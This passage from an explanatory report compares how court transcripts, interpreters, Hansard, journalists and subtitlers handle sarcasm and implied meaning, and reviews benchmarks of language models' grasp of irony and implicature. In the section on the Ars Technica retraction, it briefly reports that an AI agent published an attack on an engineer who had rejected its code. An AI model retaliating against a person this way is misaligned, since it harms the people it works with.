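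The rule in Bronston's case depends on a questioner who can follow up, which a colleague reading the notes the next morning cannot do. Literal standards can also work against people less skilled with words than a lawyer, as Demesme's request for a "lawyer dog" showed. Other areas of American law hold people responsible for what they imply. Securities law, for example, forbids companies to mislead investors with half-truths.

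### Interpreters: the same meaning in other words

An interpreter cannot keep the speaker's words, because the listener doesn't understand them. The model code for court interpreters that the National Center for State Courts published in 1995 therefore rejects word-for-word translation where it would distort the meaning. But interpreters must not add, omit or explain anything, and they must interpret every statement, even if it is rambling, obscene or fails to answer the question. If Bronston had testified in Spanish, an interpreter who clarified his second answer as "No, only the company did" would have attributed to him the false statement that the prosecutors needed.

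The codes also cover how people speak. The code of the National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators requires interpreters to keep the speaker's register (how formal or simple the language is), style and tone, along with hedges, false starts and repetitions. These rules require more than the federal transcript rules. An interpreter should convey a Spanish-speaking witness's hesitation to the jury in English, but the court reporter may leave it out of the transcript.

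If Dana made the testing remark in Spanish, the interpreter would have to recognize the sarcasm and find an English sentence that sounds equally sarcastic to an English speaker. "She objects" would be wrong even though it is true, because it replaces Dana's remark with the interpreter's explanation. The model code asks interpreters to convey a speaker's emotional emphasis without acting it out. They can do much of this through tone of voice, which isn't available in a written summary.

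Interpreters also speak in the first person. Otherwise, as NCRA's guide for lawyers shows, an answer can come out as "He says he hit him and then he hit back", which leaves it unclear who hit whom. If the lawyer addresses the witness and the interpreter speaks as the witness, the answer becomes "He hit me, and then I hit him back". AI summaries usually report speech in the third person, so they have to replace such pronouns with names, and a wrong name would misreport who hit first.

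Sometimes an interpreter has to choose a meaning. In Spanish, "su hermano" can mean his, her, their or your brother. If the context doesn't settle it, an interpreter who picks one may give the court a fact that the witness never stated. Under the judiciary interpreters' code, interpreters should seek clarification rather than guess, and under the model code they should ask the judge's permission before explaining such a problem.

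Medical interpreters have a similar duty to ask openly. Under the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care's 2005 standards of practice, an interpreter who needs clarification tells both the doctor and the patient, so that neither wonders what the other two are discussing. Interpreters should also repeat everything, including remarks that seem irrelevant or rude, and keep the speaker's tone. If a doctor proposes a third operation and the patient says "Wonderful" in a flat voice, the interpreter should say "wonderful" in the same voice and let the doctor find out how the patient feels. The standards give medical interpreters somewhat more freedom than court interpreters have, and allow them to speak up to protect a patient from serious harm.

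Changes of style can affect how people judge a witness. The linguist Susan Berk-Seligson watched interpreters in American courts and then ran experiments, which she describes in *The Bilingual Courtroom* (1990). In one, mock jurors heard a Spanish-speaking witness testify through an interpreter. Some heard the interpreter keep the witness's polite forms of address, such as "sir", and others heard the same testimony without them. Those who heard the polite version rated the witness as more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy.

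A faithfulness check that compared only the facts would find no difference between these two versions. The experiment shows that a summarizer can affect a speaker's credibility by making everyone sound equally formal, even if it gets every fact right. But the experiment measured impressions formed from a recording, so it doesn't show how often a missing "sir" would change a verdict.

In court, the interpreter's choices also become the official record. When a witness has an interpreter, the answers in a federal transcript are taken to be interpreted unless marked "(in English)". The transcript contains the interpreter's English, not the original words, so an appeal judge who reads only the transcript cannot see that the witness said "su".

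### Hansard: a report with the mistakes taken out

Reporters for Hansard, the official report of debates in the British Parliament, may edit much more than court reporters do. *Erskine May*, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, uses a 1907 select committee's definition of Hansard as "substantially the verbatim report", though not strictly verbatim, with repetitions and redundancies left out and obvious mistakes corrected. Hansard must still include everything "that adds to the meaning of the speech or illustrates the argument".

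This is close to a clean transcript, except that the editors may also correct the wording. If an MP says "the Minister have told us, has told us, that the figure are wrong", Hansard can print "the Minister has told us that the figures are wrong". The editor has to know what the MP meant to make this correction, but hardly anyone would dispute it. If the MP gives a wrong unemployment figure, the editors leave it in, because it is part of what the MP said and other MPs may already have replied to it. Ministers who find they have given the House wrong information publish a separate correction.

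In practice, Hansard's editors do more than correct mistakes. In *The Hansard hazard*, Mollin (2007) compared part of the official report with a transcript of a recording of the same sitting. Hansard left out hesitations and unfinished sentences, as its definition allows, but its editors also replaced some words and grammatical forms with more formal and conservative ones. This editing rarely matters to someone who wants to know what an MP argued, but it matters more to someone judging how annoyed or unsure the MP was. Given Berk-Seligson's experiment, it is hard to call such changes neutral.

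Hansard does not label irony. If an MP calls a disastrous policy a triumph, Hansard prints "triumph", and readers infer the irony from the rest of the speech. This is easier for them than for readers of a meeting summary, because they have the whole argument and usually know the MP's party. Hansard's reporters generally leave out heckling unless the MP who is speaking responds to it, since the response would otherwise make no sense. Notes such as "[Interruption.]" and "[Laughter.]" record that something happened without explaining it. "[Laughter.]" after "triumph" helps readers recognize the joke but doesn't show whether members were laughing with the MP or at him.

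### AI transcripts in court

Court reporters' software can turn their shorthand into text almost instantly, so they already had rules for unchecked drafts. NCRA's practice guidelines warn that such drafts may contain errors that change the meaning of testimony. Reporters should label every page as uncertified, and nobody may quote the draft or file it in court. In Texas, lawyers may not use a rough draft to contradict the certified transcript. A raw AI transcript is much like one of these drafts, but often nobody produces a certified version afterward.

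In April 2026 a federal court in California dealt with a transcript of this kind. *California Federal Court Orders Hospitality Franchisor to Show Cause Regarding Civil Contempt*, a report by the law firm Lathrop GPM, describes the case, *Camarillo Hospitality v. G6 Hospitality*. Camarillo, a franchisee, accused G6, the franchisor, of withholding money from online travel bookings in breach of a temporary restraining order. The court told the two sides to meet and narrow their disagreements. They met on Microsoft Teams, and Camarillo then filed "transcripts" of the meeting generated by the AI service Otter.ai. Camarillo argued that they contained admissions by G6, while G6's lawyer argued that they proved someone had recorded him without his consent, in violation of California law.

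In its order of April 24, the court declined to rely on the transcripts. It found that both sides were generally unfamiliar with how Otter.ai worked and did not know whether its record of the meeting was accurate or trustworthy. Camarillo did not need the supposed admissions, because the court found from other evidence that G6 had failed to release $406,958. It ordered G6 to pay within 48 hours or explain why the court should not hold it in contempt.

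The order doesn't ban AI transcripts. Camarillo might have done better with the audio, or with a sworn statement from someone who had attended the meeting and checked the transcript. But even a word-perfect transcript would not have settled whether G6's lawyer had admitted anything. Lawyers often say things like "suppose we did hold it back" for the sake of argument, and a judge would have to decide whether G6's lawyer was doing that.

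Another federal court left the question of reliability open that August. In *Greco v. Lane*, a plaintiff in Nevada wanted to use an AI voice recorder to make a second record of depositions. The lawyer Berman reports in *Use of an A.I. Recorder in Depositions?* that the court found no procedural defect in the request, because federal rules let any party add another method of recording if it gives notice. The request was moot because the depositions would not go ahead as planned, and the other side could still object if the plaintiff tried again. Berman wonders which side would then have to prove that the tool is reliable, and whether it has a known error rate.

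Professional bodies have mostly urged caution. NCRA, whose members compete with this software, adopted a resolution calling on courts and lawyers to address the ethical and legal issues that AI, speech recognition and digital recording raise in proceedings without a stenographer. According to ABA Journal's *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say*, a 2025 formal opinion from the New York City Bar Association advised lawyers to consider whether using AI to record, transcribe and summarize is prudent, and to tell clients about the disadvantages.

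Doug Raymond, a lawyer quoted in the ABA Journal, wants company minutes to be accurate but also to have "the emphasis that the board would like". A court reporter who took instructions about emphasis would break the profession's rules. Minutes are a summary that the board adopts, so the board has a say in how they present its discussion, although a shareholder who later sues the company may want to know what the directors actually said. An AI system that writes minutes needs instructions on whether to record what the directors said or write a summary with the board's preferred emphasis.

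### Who decides on the meaning, and who can correct the record

| Record | Who decides what the speaker meant | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| US court transcript | The judge or jury, after the lawyers' questions | The reporter before certifying it; the court if the parties disagree |
| Interpreted speech | The interpreter as far as translation requires, then the listener | The interpreter, openly and as soon as possible |
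| Hansard | The editors for obvious slips, otherwise the reader | The editors; MPs can suggest changes that don't alter the sense |

Speakers in all three traditions have some influence over the record, but they cannot simply replace their words with ones they would have preferred. In a federal deposition, a witness can ask to review the transcript and then list changes, including changes of substance, with a reason for each. The original answers remain available, so a lawyer can still ask the witness about the difference. Courts disagree about how far these changes may contradict the testimony. Transcripts also keep testimony that a judge has ordered struck from the record, along with the order, so that an appeal court can review the decision.

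The White House press office itself moved an apostrophe in the transcript of Biden's remark about garbage. An MP who wanted a similar change in Hansard would have to persuade its editors that the new version was what the MP had said.

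## How do journalists and subtitlers report tone and implied meaning?

A journalist covering a speech leaves most of it out and must decide whether to quote or paraphrase each remark they keep. As in meeting notes, a quotation must use the speaker's own words, while a paraphrase only has to keep the meaning. Subtitlers keep nearly all the words, but they write for viewers who cannot hear how the speaker said them.

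### What news agencies allow inside quotation marks

The Associated Press (2024), a US news agency, tells writers in its stylebook never to alter quotations, "even to correct minor grammatical errors or word usage" (quoted by the Canadian Journalism Foundation). They may replace a casual slip of the tongue with an ellipsis, but only with extreme caution. If they have doubts about a quote, they should leave it out or ask the speaker to clarify.

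Reuters, the other large English-language agency, is slightly less strict than the Associated Press. Its handbook, *Standards & Values*, calls quotes "sacrosanct" but lets reporters delete a redundant word or clause if the sense stays the same. Correcting a grammatical error "may be valid", but rewording a whole phrase is not. If an MP said "the figure are wrong", a Reuters reporter could therefore probably print "the figures are wrong", as Hansard would, while an Associated Press reporter would have to print the mistake or paraphrase.

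A partial quote puts only a few of the speaker's words in quotation marks. The Associated Press advises reporters to avoid such fragments, Reuters warns that selective quoting can be unbalanced, and the Online News Association suggests that newsrooms prefer whole, unedited quotes. For example, a report of the invented meeting might state that Dana said "sure" when the manager asked about shipping on Friday. Dana did say that word, but the report would give the opposite of Dana's answer.

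Reuters also tells reporters to describe body language, such as a smile or a wink, that may affect the sense of a quote. A reporter who saw Dana's face could write that Dana said it "with a roll of the eyes". This gives readers evidence about the remark and lets them draw their own conclusions, just as a court reporter does by noting that a witness wept.

### Said, admitted, claimed and joked

The verb that introduces a remark can also affect how readers take it. A teaching handout from Oxford University Press warns student reporters that "claimed" casts doubt and that "admitted" implies the speaker conceded or confessed. It also advises against "believe", "feel" and "hope", because reporters know only what people tell them. Reuters also warns about "insists", which might suggest that the reporter is taking sides, and "refute", which means to disprove.

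Suppose Lee says, "I haven't read the specs." Each verb below gives readers a different idea of the situation.

| Report | What the verb adds |
|---|---|
| Lee said he hadn't read the specs. | Nothing about Lee's attitude |
| Lee admitted he hadn't read the specs. | Lee should have read them, or had been hiding it |
| Lee claimed he hadn't read the specs. | Lee may be lying |
| Lee insisted he hadn't read the specs. | Somebody had doubted it |
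| Lee joked that he hadn't read the specs. | Lee wasn't serious, and may well have read them |

Any of these verbs could be accurate. If two colleagues had challenged Lee and he had repeated himself, "insisted" would be fair. But every verb except "said" adds an interpretation that readers barely notice and can't check unless the report also describes what happened.

A paraphrase can misreport sarcasm even when it follows a neutral verb like "said". If Dana was being sarcastic, "Dana said that nobody needed testing" gets Dana's meaning wrong. "Dana joked that nobody needed testing" is better because it shows that the remark wasn't literal, but it suggests that Dana had no serious point. "Dana objected sarcastically" conveys both the tone and the point, and works best next to Dana's exact words.

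### Masson v. New Yorker Magazine

In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far a writer can alter a quotation before it becomes false. Janet Malcolm, a writer for the magazine, had interviewed Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst who lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives after he turned against Freud's theories. Her article quoted him at length, and one reviewer concluded that Masson's own words showed him to be a "grandiose egotist".

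Masson sued for libel. The case narrowed to six passages that did not match anything in more than 40 hours of taped interviews. Malcolm said she had not taped every conversation, and that she had typed up her notes of the others and thrown away the originals. The lower courts had dismissed the case before trial, so the Supreme Court had to assume that Masson was telling the truth about what he had said, except where the tapes showed otherwise. Four of the passages show how the Court compared the published quotations with what Masson had said.

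| In the article | On the tapes | Could a jury find a material change in meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Masson was "like an intellectual gigolo" to two senior colleagues | They thought he was "much too junior" for them to be seen with | Yes |
| He took the middle name Moussaieff because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it" | No |
| He did not know why he had put an insulting remark in a lecture | He put it in because it was true | Yes |
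| He refused to keep quiet when a colleague called silence "the honorable thing to do" | The colleague also said that he would save face and might get his job back | Yes |

Masson was a public figure, so he had to prove that Malcolm published something she knew was false, or that she recklessly ignored whether it was true. He argued that any deliberate change to a quotation, other than correcting grammar or syntax, met this standard.

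Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the Court, rejected that argument. Reporters who work from notes often have to reconstruct what a speaker said, and even with a tape they have to add punctuation and cut rambling passages. Correcting an obvious slip, such as one name used for another, can preserve the speaker's intended meaning, while an exact quotation out of context can distort it. Kennedy thought a jury could separate clean-up from other changes only by asking what the words convey to a reasonable reader. An alteration therefore counts as a knowing falsehood only if it "results in a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement".

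This meaning includes what a speaker's manner conveys. In another passage, Malcolm quoted Masson as predicting that analysts would call him the greatest analyst "who ever lived" after Freud. Masson made large claims for his work on the tapes, but the Court found nothing there with the same arrogant tone. It held that a jury could find the difference damaging.

The Court also rejected the appeals court's more lenient rule, which protected altered quotations as long as they were a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said. Kennedy accepted that writers need this freedom when they describe an ambiguous source in their own words. But quotation marks indicate that the writer is not interpreting, and under that rule readers could no longer tell a speaker's statements from a journalist's interpretation of them.

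Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, thought that Kennedy's test was still too generous. He argued that a writer who puts words in quotation marks, knowing that the speaker never said them, has published a known falsehood. White complained that under the majority's rule "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much". Writers who can't remember the exact words can leave out the quotation marks. His argument is even stronger for an AI summarizer, which has the transcript and can copy from it.

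The decision sent the case back to the lower courts, where Masson eventually lost. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a second jury found that some of the statements were false and one was defamatory, but that Malcolm had not been reckless.

Applied to Dana's "Oh, sure. Who needs testing?", the Court's test gives these results:

- "Sure. Who needs testing?" loses a little of the sarcasm, but probably not enough to matter.
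- "We don't need testing" fails. It turns an objection into agreement, and it could damage an engineer's reputation.
- "We can't ship without testing" might pass, because it keeps Dana's point. The Associated Press would forbid it, and White would call it false.
- "Oh, sure", quoted alone, contains only words that Dana said but reverses the meaning.

Comparing words is enough to catch the second and third versions, but catching the fourth requires working out what Dana meant. A summarizer that misses the sarcasm would also fail to detect a material change in "We don't need testing."

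### The dispute over "sanewashing"

During the 2024 US presidential campaign, critics accused news organizations of "sanewashing" Donald Trump. They meant that reporters' tidy paraphrases of his rambling remarks made him sound more coherent than he was. The journalist Parker Molloy made this case in The New Republic that September and called the practice a form of misinformation.

That same week, at the Economic Club of New York, a questioner asked Trump what specific legislation he would support to make child care affordable. Trump mentioned Senator Marco Rubio and his own daughter Ivanka, said that "child care is child care", and moved on to tariffs. He said tariffs would bring in so much money that child care would be cheap by comparison. Some news reports said Trump had suggested tariffs could help with the cost of child care.

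Defenders of the press replied that reporters have to select and condense. *Handle Interview Edits with Care*, guidance from the US public broadcaster PBS, likewise treats selection as basic to a producer's craft. It lets producers join remarks from different parts of an interview if the result is fair to the speaker.

Exact transcription can also make almost anyone look bad. Indiana University's *How much tampering with quotations can journalists ethically do?* gives the example of Murray Kempton, a columnist with a precise and elegant style. In a verbatim interview transcript, one of his replies begins "Well, I mean, you know". Calling a speaker "incoherent" is also an interpretation. Trump, for example, says he changes the subject on purpose and ties everything together at the end, a technique he calls "the weave".

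But routine tidying can hide something voters would want to know. The Los Angeles Times' *Wide Respect for Sanctity of the Spoken Word* reports that when the columnist Mike Royko began tape-recording Chicago City Council meetings and quoting the members, readers thought for a while that he was joking, because they "didn't know aldermen talked that way".

The Reuters handbook says that reporters should neither clean up inelegant phrases to make people look good nor print them to expose people to ridicule, and that paraphrase usually resolves the dilemma. In the case of Trump's answer, though, the critics objected to the paraphrase.

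The paraphrase about tariffs was a fair reading of part of Trump's answer, and its defenders are right that a summary has to leave out most of how somebody talks. But it concealed something important, as the critics say, because the questioner asked for legislation and Trump named none. "Bronston said the company had an account in Zurich" hides an evasion in much the same way. A reporter could have included Trump's evasion in one sentence, without judging his state of mind: "Asked what legislation he would support, Trump named none and said that tariff revenue would far exceed the cost of child care."

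AI summaries can mislead in the same way, because language models write fluent sentences even when the speaker was confused. Suppose Dana's manager spends five minutes on the launch, mentions a pilot, worries about the budget and decides nothing. The summary "The manager outlined a phased launch, starting with a pilot" is clear, but the plan may be the summarizer's invention. PBS lets producers condense quotations but not assemble a sentence from scattered fragments, even if it sounds like something the speaker might have said. A summarizer could follow a similar rule for paraphrases and avoid connecting remarks that the speaker didn't connect.

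Tidying should also be consistent. In the Canadian Journalism Foundation's discussion, one journalist asks why a reporter who cleans up a premier's slip wouldn't do the same for a fisherman. If an AI tool polishes a manager's remarks but quotes a junior employee word for word, readers will get the wrong impression of both.

### An AI paraphrase printed as a quotation

On February 13, 2026, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected code written by an AI agent. The agent had then published a piece attacking him. Ars Technica's article attributed several quotations to Shambaugh, who pointed out that he had never said them.

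Two days later the site replaced the article with a retraction. In Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), editor-in-chief Ken Fisher wrote that the article had contained "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" and called this a serious failure of the site's standards. "Direct quotations must always reflect what a source actually said," he added. He had reviewed recent work and found no other cases.

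OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, identifies the tools as ChatGPT and an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The reporter, Benj Edwards, said on social media that he had wanted to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog but ended up with a paraphrase, which he mistook for the original. Futurism's *Drawing Lines* confirmed that Ars Technica later dismissed him.

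Fisher applied a stricter standard than the Supreme Court's. Even if the paraphrases had matched Shambaugh's views perfectly, they would not have been his words. Edwards could have caught this mistake by searching the blog for each quotation. But a search can't show whether a paraphrase is fair, so the same sentences would have been harder to check without quotation marks.

### How subtitles mark sarcasm

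Subtitles that record only the words give deaf viewers less than hearing viewers get, so the BBC's guidelines ask subtitlers to interpret. According to Clevercast's *BBC Subtitling Guidelines*, a summary by a video streaming company, subtitlers mark sarcasm with a question mark in brackets, label whispers and put stressed words in capitals. Stagetext's *Digital subtitling Guidelines* (2017), from a British charity that captions live performances, also uses an exclamation mark in brackets, as in "Charming(!)".

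With this convention, Dana's remark becomes "Oh, sure. Who needs testing(?)" This marked interpretation takes only three characters, which suits subtitles because they have to be short. But the convention gives subtitlers no way to show that they are unsure. "Well, that's great news(!)" presents Sam as sarcastic, and without the mark viewers will probably take Sam to be sincere. The subtitler of a drama can usually find out which is right by watching the next scene, but in a meeting, what the speaker meant may never become clear.

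Stagetext says that descriptions of a voice "should be factual rather than interpretive", such as "[WHISPER]" and "[SHOUTS]". Its marks for sarcasm don't meet that standard, since they tell viewers what the speaker meant. The exception makes sense because a viewer who misses the sarcasm in "Charming" gets the opposite of the intended meaning, while one who doesn't know that a character is shouting misses only some of the drama.

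American captions usually put a description in brackets before the words. Keywords LA's *Speaker ID*, a captioning firm's guide, includes "[whispering]", "[voice breaking]" and "[in slurred voice]", and its instructions for Netflix are to write "[laughs]" instead of "ha-ha". "[voice breaking]" describes the sound and leaves viewers to decide whether the character is grieving or relieved. If Dana had laughed, a captioner could write "[laughs] Oh, sure. Who needs testing?" If Dana had spoken flatly, "[flatly]" would help, though less than the BBC's mark.

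### Automatic captions that label tone

Google added Expressive Captions to Android phones in December 2024. The feature captions speech as it plays, using capitals for loud or excited speech and labels for sounds such as sighs, gasps and applause. Google later added labels for emotions, such as "[joy]" and "[sadness]".

The capitals, like "[SHOUTS]", mostly show how intense the speech sounded. An emotion label such as "[joy]" describes what the speaker felt, so it depends on how well software can judge a voice. Live captions also have to appear within seconds, so the software can't wait to check whether Sam goes on to complain about the delay.

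There is some evidence that deaf and hard-of-hearing people want more expressive captions. For *Visualization of Speech Prosody and Emotion in Captions* (2023), de Lacerda Pataca and colleagues interviewed eight of them about online meetings with hearing coworkers. The researchers found that ordinary automatic captions made speech seem dull and ambiguous, and that the interviewees regularly felt excluded. They then designed captions that changed the look of the text to show emotion, prosody or both, and 16 deaf and hard-of-hearing people compared these with ordinary captions. The emotion-based captions conveyed emotion and emphasis better but were moderately less legible.

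This was a small study, and a preference for expressive captions doesn't mean the labels are correct. If the software printed "[joy]" before Sam's "Well, that's great news", a hearing colleague could check the label against Sam's voice, but a deaf colleague could check it only against Sam's face and the rest of the conversation.

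## How well can AI infer intent from words and context?

Most summarizers work from a transcript, so they have to judge what speakers meant without hearing them. People do the same when they read an email, using the words and whatever they know about the situation. Probability theory precisely describes this kind of inference and helps explain where language models go wrong.

### Sam's "great news" as a calculation

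When the manager announces the delay, Sam is either relieved or annoyed. A reader who sees "Well, that's great news" can consider how likely each feeling was beforehand, and how likely a person with that feeling would be to choose these words. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, multiplies the two:

P(meaning | words) ∝ P(words | meaning) × P(meaning)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to", so the reader rescales the results to add up to 100%.

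Suppose, using invented numbers, that a relieved colleague would say these words 30% of the time and an annoyed one 10% of the time, since most annoyed people complain openly or keep quiet. A reader who knows nothing about Sam might assume relief and annoyance are equally likely. In 100 such meetings, Sam would then say the words 15 times out of relief and 5 times out of annoyance, so the remark has a 15 in 20 chance of being sincere.

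| What the reader knows about Sam | Chance of relief before the remark | Chance that the remark is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 75% |
| Sam had opposed the launch date as too early | 90% | 96% |
| Sam had promised a customer the launch date | 10% | 25% |

The words, the 30% and the 10% are the same in each case. Only the reader's knowledge of Sam differs, and that is enough to make the remark probably sarcastic instead of probably sincere.

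The chance that Sam was sincere also depends on what the others in the room know. If everyone had heard about the promise, Sam could count on them to catch the sarcasm and would be more likely to risk it. If that raises the 10% to 20%, the chance that Sam was sincere falls from 25% to 14%. A summarizer that has only the transcript would still estimate it at 75%.

### The Rational Speech Act model

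The calculation above simply assumed how often each kind of speaker would choose the words. The Rational Speech Act model (RSA), which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, derives these probabilities by imagining a speaker and a listener who reason about each other. It has three parts, in which u is the utterance and m a possible meaning:

- Literal listener: L0(m | u) ∝ P(m) if u is literally true of m, and 0 otherwise
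- Speaker: S1(u | m) ∝ L0(m | u)^α × P(u)
- Pragmatic listener: L1(m | u) ∝ S1(u | m) × P(m)

The exponent α sets how strongly the speaker prefers the clearest wording, and P(u) is how common the utterance is in general.

Suppose Dana reports, "Some of the tests failed." Either all of them failed or only some did, and a listener initially gives each possibility a 50% chance. Assume that α is 1 and that the only words available are "some" and "all," which are equally common.

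1. "Some" is literally true in both cases, so a literal listener stays at 50%. "All" would leave only one possibility.
2. If only some tests failed, Dana has to say "some". If all of them failed, "all" gets the message across with certainty and "some" only half the time, so Dana would say "all" two times in three and "some" one time in three.
3. The pragmatic listener compares the two cases. "Some" is three times as likely if only some tests failed, so the listener concludes with 75% confidence that not all of them did.

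With α at 4, the confidence rises to 94%. This is Grice's reasoning with numbers attached.

The model can't handle irony in this form. "Great news" is literally true only of good news, so the literal listener gives the annoyed meaning a probability of zero, and nothing in the later steps can raise it. Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)²*, prove that this holds for any meaning the words literally exclude. Earlier researchers had got around the problem by also modeling the speaker's emotions. *(RSA)²* instead adds a variable r for the speaker's rhetorical strategy, such as speaking literally or ironically. The listener works out the meaning under each strategy and then averages, giving more weight to the likelier strategies:

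P(m | u) = sum over r of P(m | u, r) × P(r | u)

Sam is relieved if speaking literally and annoyed if being ironic, so the chance that Sam is annoyed equals the chance that Sam is being ironic. The formula allows for the ironic meaning, but someone still has to estimate how likely irony is.

In a test with remarks such as "The weather is amazing" about a picture of a blizzard, the new model's probabilities differed from people's by 0.123 on average, compared with 0.128 for the model with emotions. But human participants supplied the probabilities of irony, and estimating those is the hardest part of the problem.

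### The same remark in a sincere and an ironic context

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues then had a language model estimate everything, including the chance of irony. In one scenario, a new student has done poorly on her entrance exam, and a teacher tells the principal, "This one is really sharp." When asked what the teacher meant, Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave a 99% probability to "The student is smart."

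The researchers also rewrote each ironic scenario so that the speaker was sincere. If the student had done well, for example, the teacher's remark would be a compliment. A model that always interprets remarks literally, or always interprets them as ironic, will therefore fail half the test. The test set had 25 ironic and 25 sincere scenarios, each with four possible meanings.

When asked directly, Mistral gave the correct meaning an average probability of 48% in the ironic scenarios and 95% in the sincere ones. Adding a step in which it estimated the speaker's strategy raised the figure for the ironic scenarios above 80%, but in the version that did best overall, the figure for the sincere ones fell to 77%. Mistral was now overestimating the chance of irony in the sincere scenarios, putting it at 45%, though its estimate of 88% for the ironic ones was reasonable.

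The researchers also removed Mistral's estimate of how likely each meaning was in the situation before anyone spoke. This lowered the average probability of the correct meaning from 84% to 51% in the best version with the full speaker-and-listener reasoning. The reasoning itself added little and, as in Sam's case, knowledge of the situation contributed most.

### Three ways to misread a speaker

These results involve two opposite errors, and records of meetings are open to a third:

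- **Taking irony literally.** The notes say that Dana agreed to ship without testing.
- **Seeing irony where there is none.** Sam is relieved, and the notes say that Sam complained sarcastically about the delay.
- **Stating an implicature the speaker did not intend.** Lee says, "I'm away from Wednesday", meaning that the specs would have to arrive by Tuesday, and the notes say that Lee refused to review them.

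Prompting a model to catch more sarcasm can also make it see sarcasm where there is none. *Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) labeled lines of television dialogue as not sarcastic or as one of seven types of sarcasm, such as deadpan or polite. When prompted to reason step by step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, correctly recognized 91% of the lines that were not sarcastic. When prompted to compare the emotion of the line with the emotion of the situation, it identified most types of sarcasm better but recognized only 66% of the non-sarcastic lines. In one scene, a character teases a friend about "Liars' Lane" and calls him "you big liar". The annotators considered this playful, but every model labeled it obnoxious sarcasm.

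False alarms matter more in a meeting than in a test split evenly between sarcastic and sincere remarks, because most remarks in a meeting are sincere. Suppose a meeting has 500 remarks, of which 10 are sarcastic. A system that recognizes 91% of sincere remarks would wrongly label about 44 of them as sarcastic, and one that recognizes 66% would mislabel about 167. Either way, false alarms would far outnumber the sarcastic remarks. Ordinary remarks about budgets are probably easier to classify than television banter, so the real numbers should be lower. Even so, a summarizer needs a very low false alarm rate for its sarcasm labels to be useful.

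Arai and Ren (2026) study the third error in *DRInQ*. They put the same question into different situations and asked what the speaker was implying. For example, when a timid guest says "Don't you feel cold?" to a host sitting beside an open window, the guest is asking the host to close it. On 400 difficult items with five options each, the best of 12 models, OpenAI's o3, chose people's consensus answer 67% of the time, compared with 88% for individual people. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers chose some of these items for low agreement between models and people.

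The models' wrong answers were often harsher or more specific than the situation justified. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose the meaning "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who had refused to turn the music up sheepishly asks for it to be turned down. People took this as a request, but a model interpreted it as an apology. A summarizer that made such mistakes would record conflict or remorse that nobody expressed.

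GPT-5-nano, a small model, went from 41% accuracy on the full dataset to as much as 73% when prompts included instructions to interpret charitably, stay close to the evidence or work through the context in steps. These instructions made little difference to larger models.

### Indirect answers, then and now

In 2023, Laura Ruis and colleagues published an early test of whether language models understand indirect answers like Lee's. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people averaged 86.2% on the test, while GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, scored 82.3% with one worked example. GPT-4 reached 86.5% when it had five examples and reasoned step by step. An OpenAI model from the same period, text-davinci-003, scored 63% without examples. Kou and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, an open model small enough to run on a good home computer, now scores 80% to 84% without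 examples. A small model can now reach scores that required the world's best model in 2023, and the test has little room left to show further progress.

Newer tests are harder. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) compares invented two-line dialogues with remarks from real telephone conversations. In one of the calls, a speaker says, "We're close to the golf course", implying that the family plays golf near home.

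| Recognized the implicature | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Invented dialogues | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| Real conversations | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |

On the real conversations, the other leading models in the comparison did worse than a coin toss. People also found the real remarks harder than the invented ones. The comparison included only 50 real items, and stronger models have come out since, but the drop from invented to real dialogue matters for meeting summaries.

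These models erred on the side of caution, unlike those in Arai and Ren's test. The format explains part of the difference, because Arai and Ren made models choose one of five interpretations, while this test asked whether a single interpretation was true or false. A cautious reader might well answer "false" to the claim about golf, since living near a course doesn't prove that anyone plays. The test would count that as an error, though leaving the claim out of the minutes might be wise. Because every item in the recognition test contained a real implicature, a model that answered "true" to everything would have scored 100%.

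The researchers also tested whether models can detect when a speaker takes back an implicature. The golf speaker, for example, goes on to say that the house is taking up their time. The best model, Qwen 3 32B with its reasoning mode on, recognized both the implicature and its cancellation in 40% of the real conversations, compared with 72% for people.

Longer reasoning can improve or worsen a model's ability to infer intent. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can often choose how long they do so. Kou and colleagues varied this length and found that longer reasoning made 30 of 40 open models, as well as GPT-5, more literal about "some" or "or". For example, the models became less likely to infer from "some students passed" that the speaker believed not all had. Qwen3-8B made this inference 52% of the time when the researchers cut its reasoning off early,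 but only 1% of the time when it finished reasoning. Its reasoning had evidently moved from the ordinary meaning to the literal one. Yet longer reasoning also raised the same model's accuracy on one set of indirect answers by 17.5 points.

The pattern didn't hold for every model. DeepSeek-V4 became less literal about "some", and the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on how the researchers phrased the question. The literal reading of "some" is also defensible, and a summarizer can avoid the problem by keeping the speaker's word. It can safely write "Some of the tests failed" in the minutes however it interprets "some".

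No single test covers all three errors well.

| Test | Taking irony literally | Seeing irony where there is none | Stating an unintended implicature |
|---|---|---|---|
| *(RSA)²* scenarios | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Sarc7* | Yes | Yes | No |
| *DRInQ* | Not separately | Not separately | Yes |
| Real and invented dialogues with cancellations | No | No | Only if the speaker takes the implicature back |

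### Why accuracy has a ceiling

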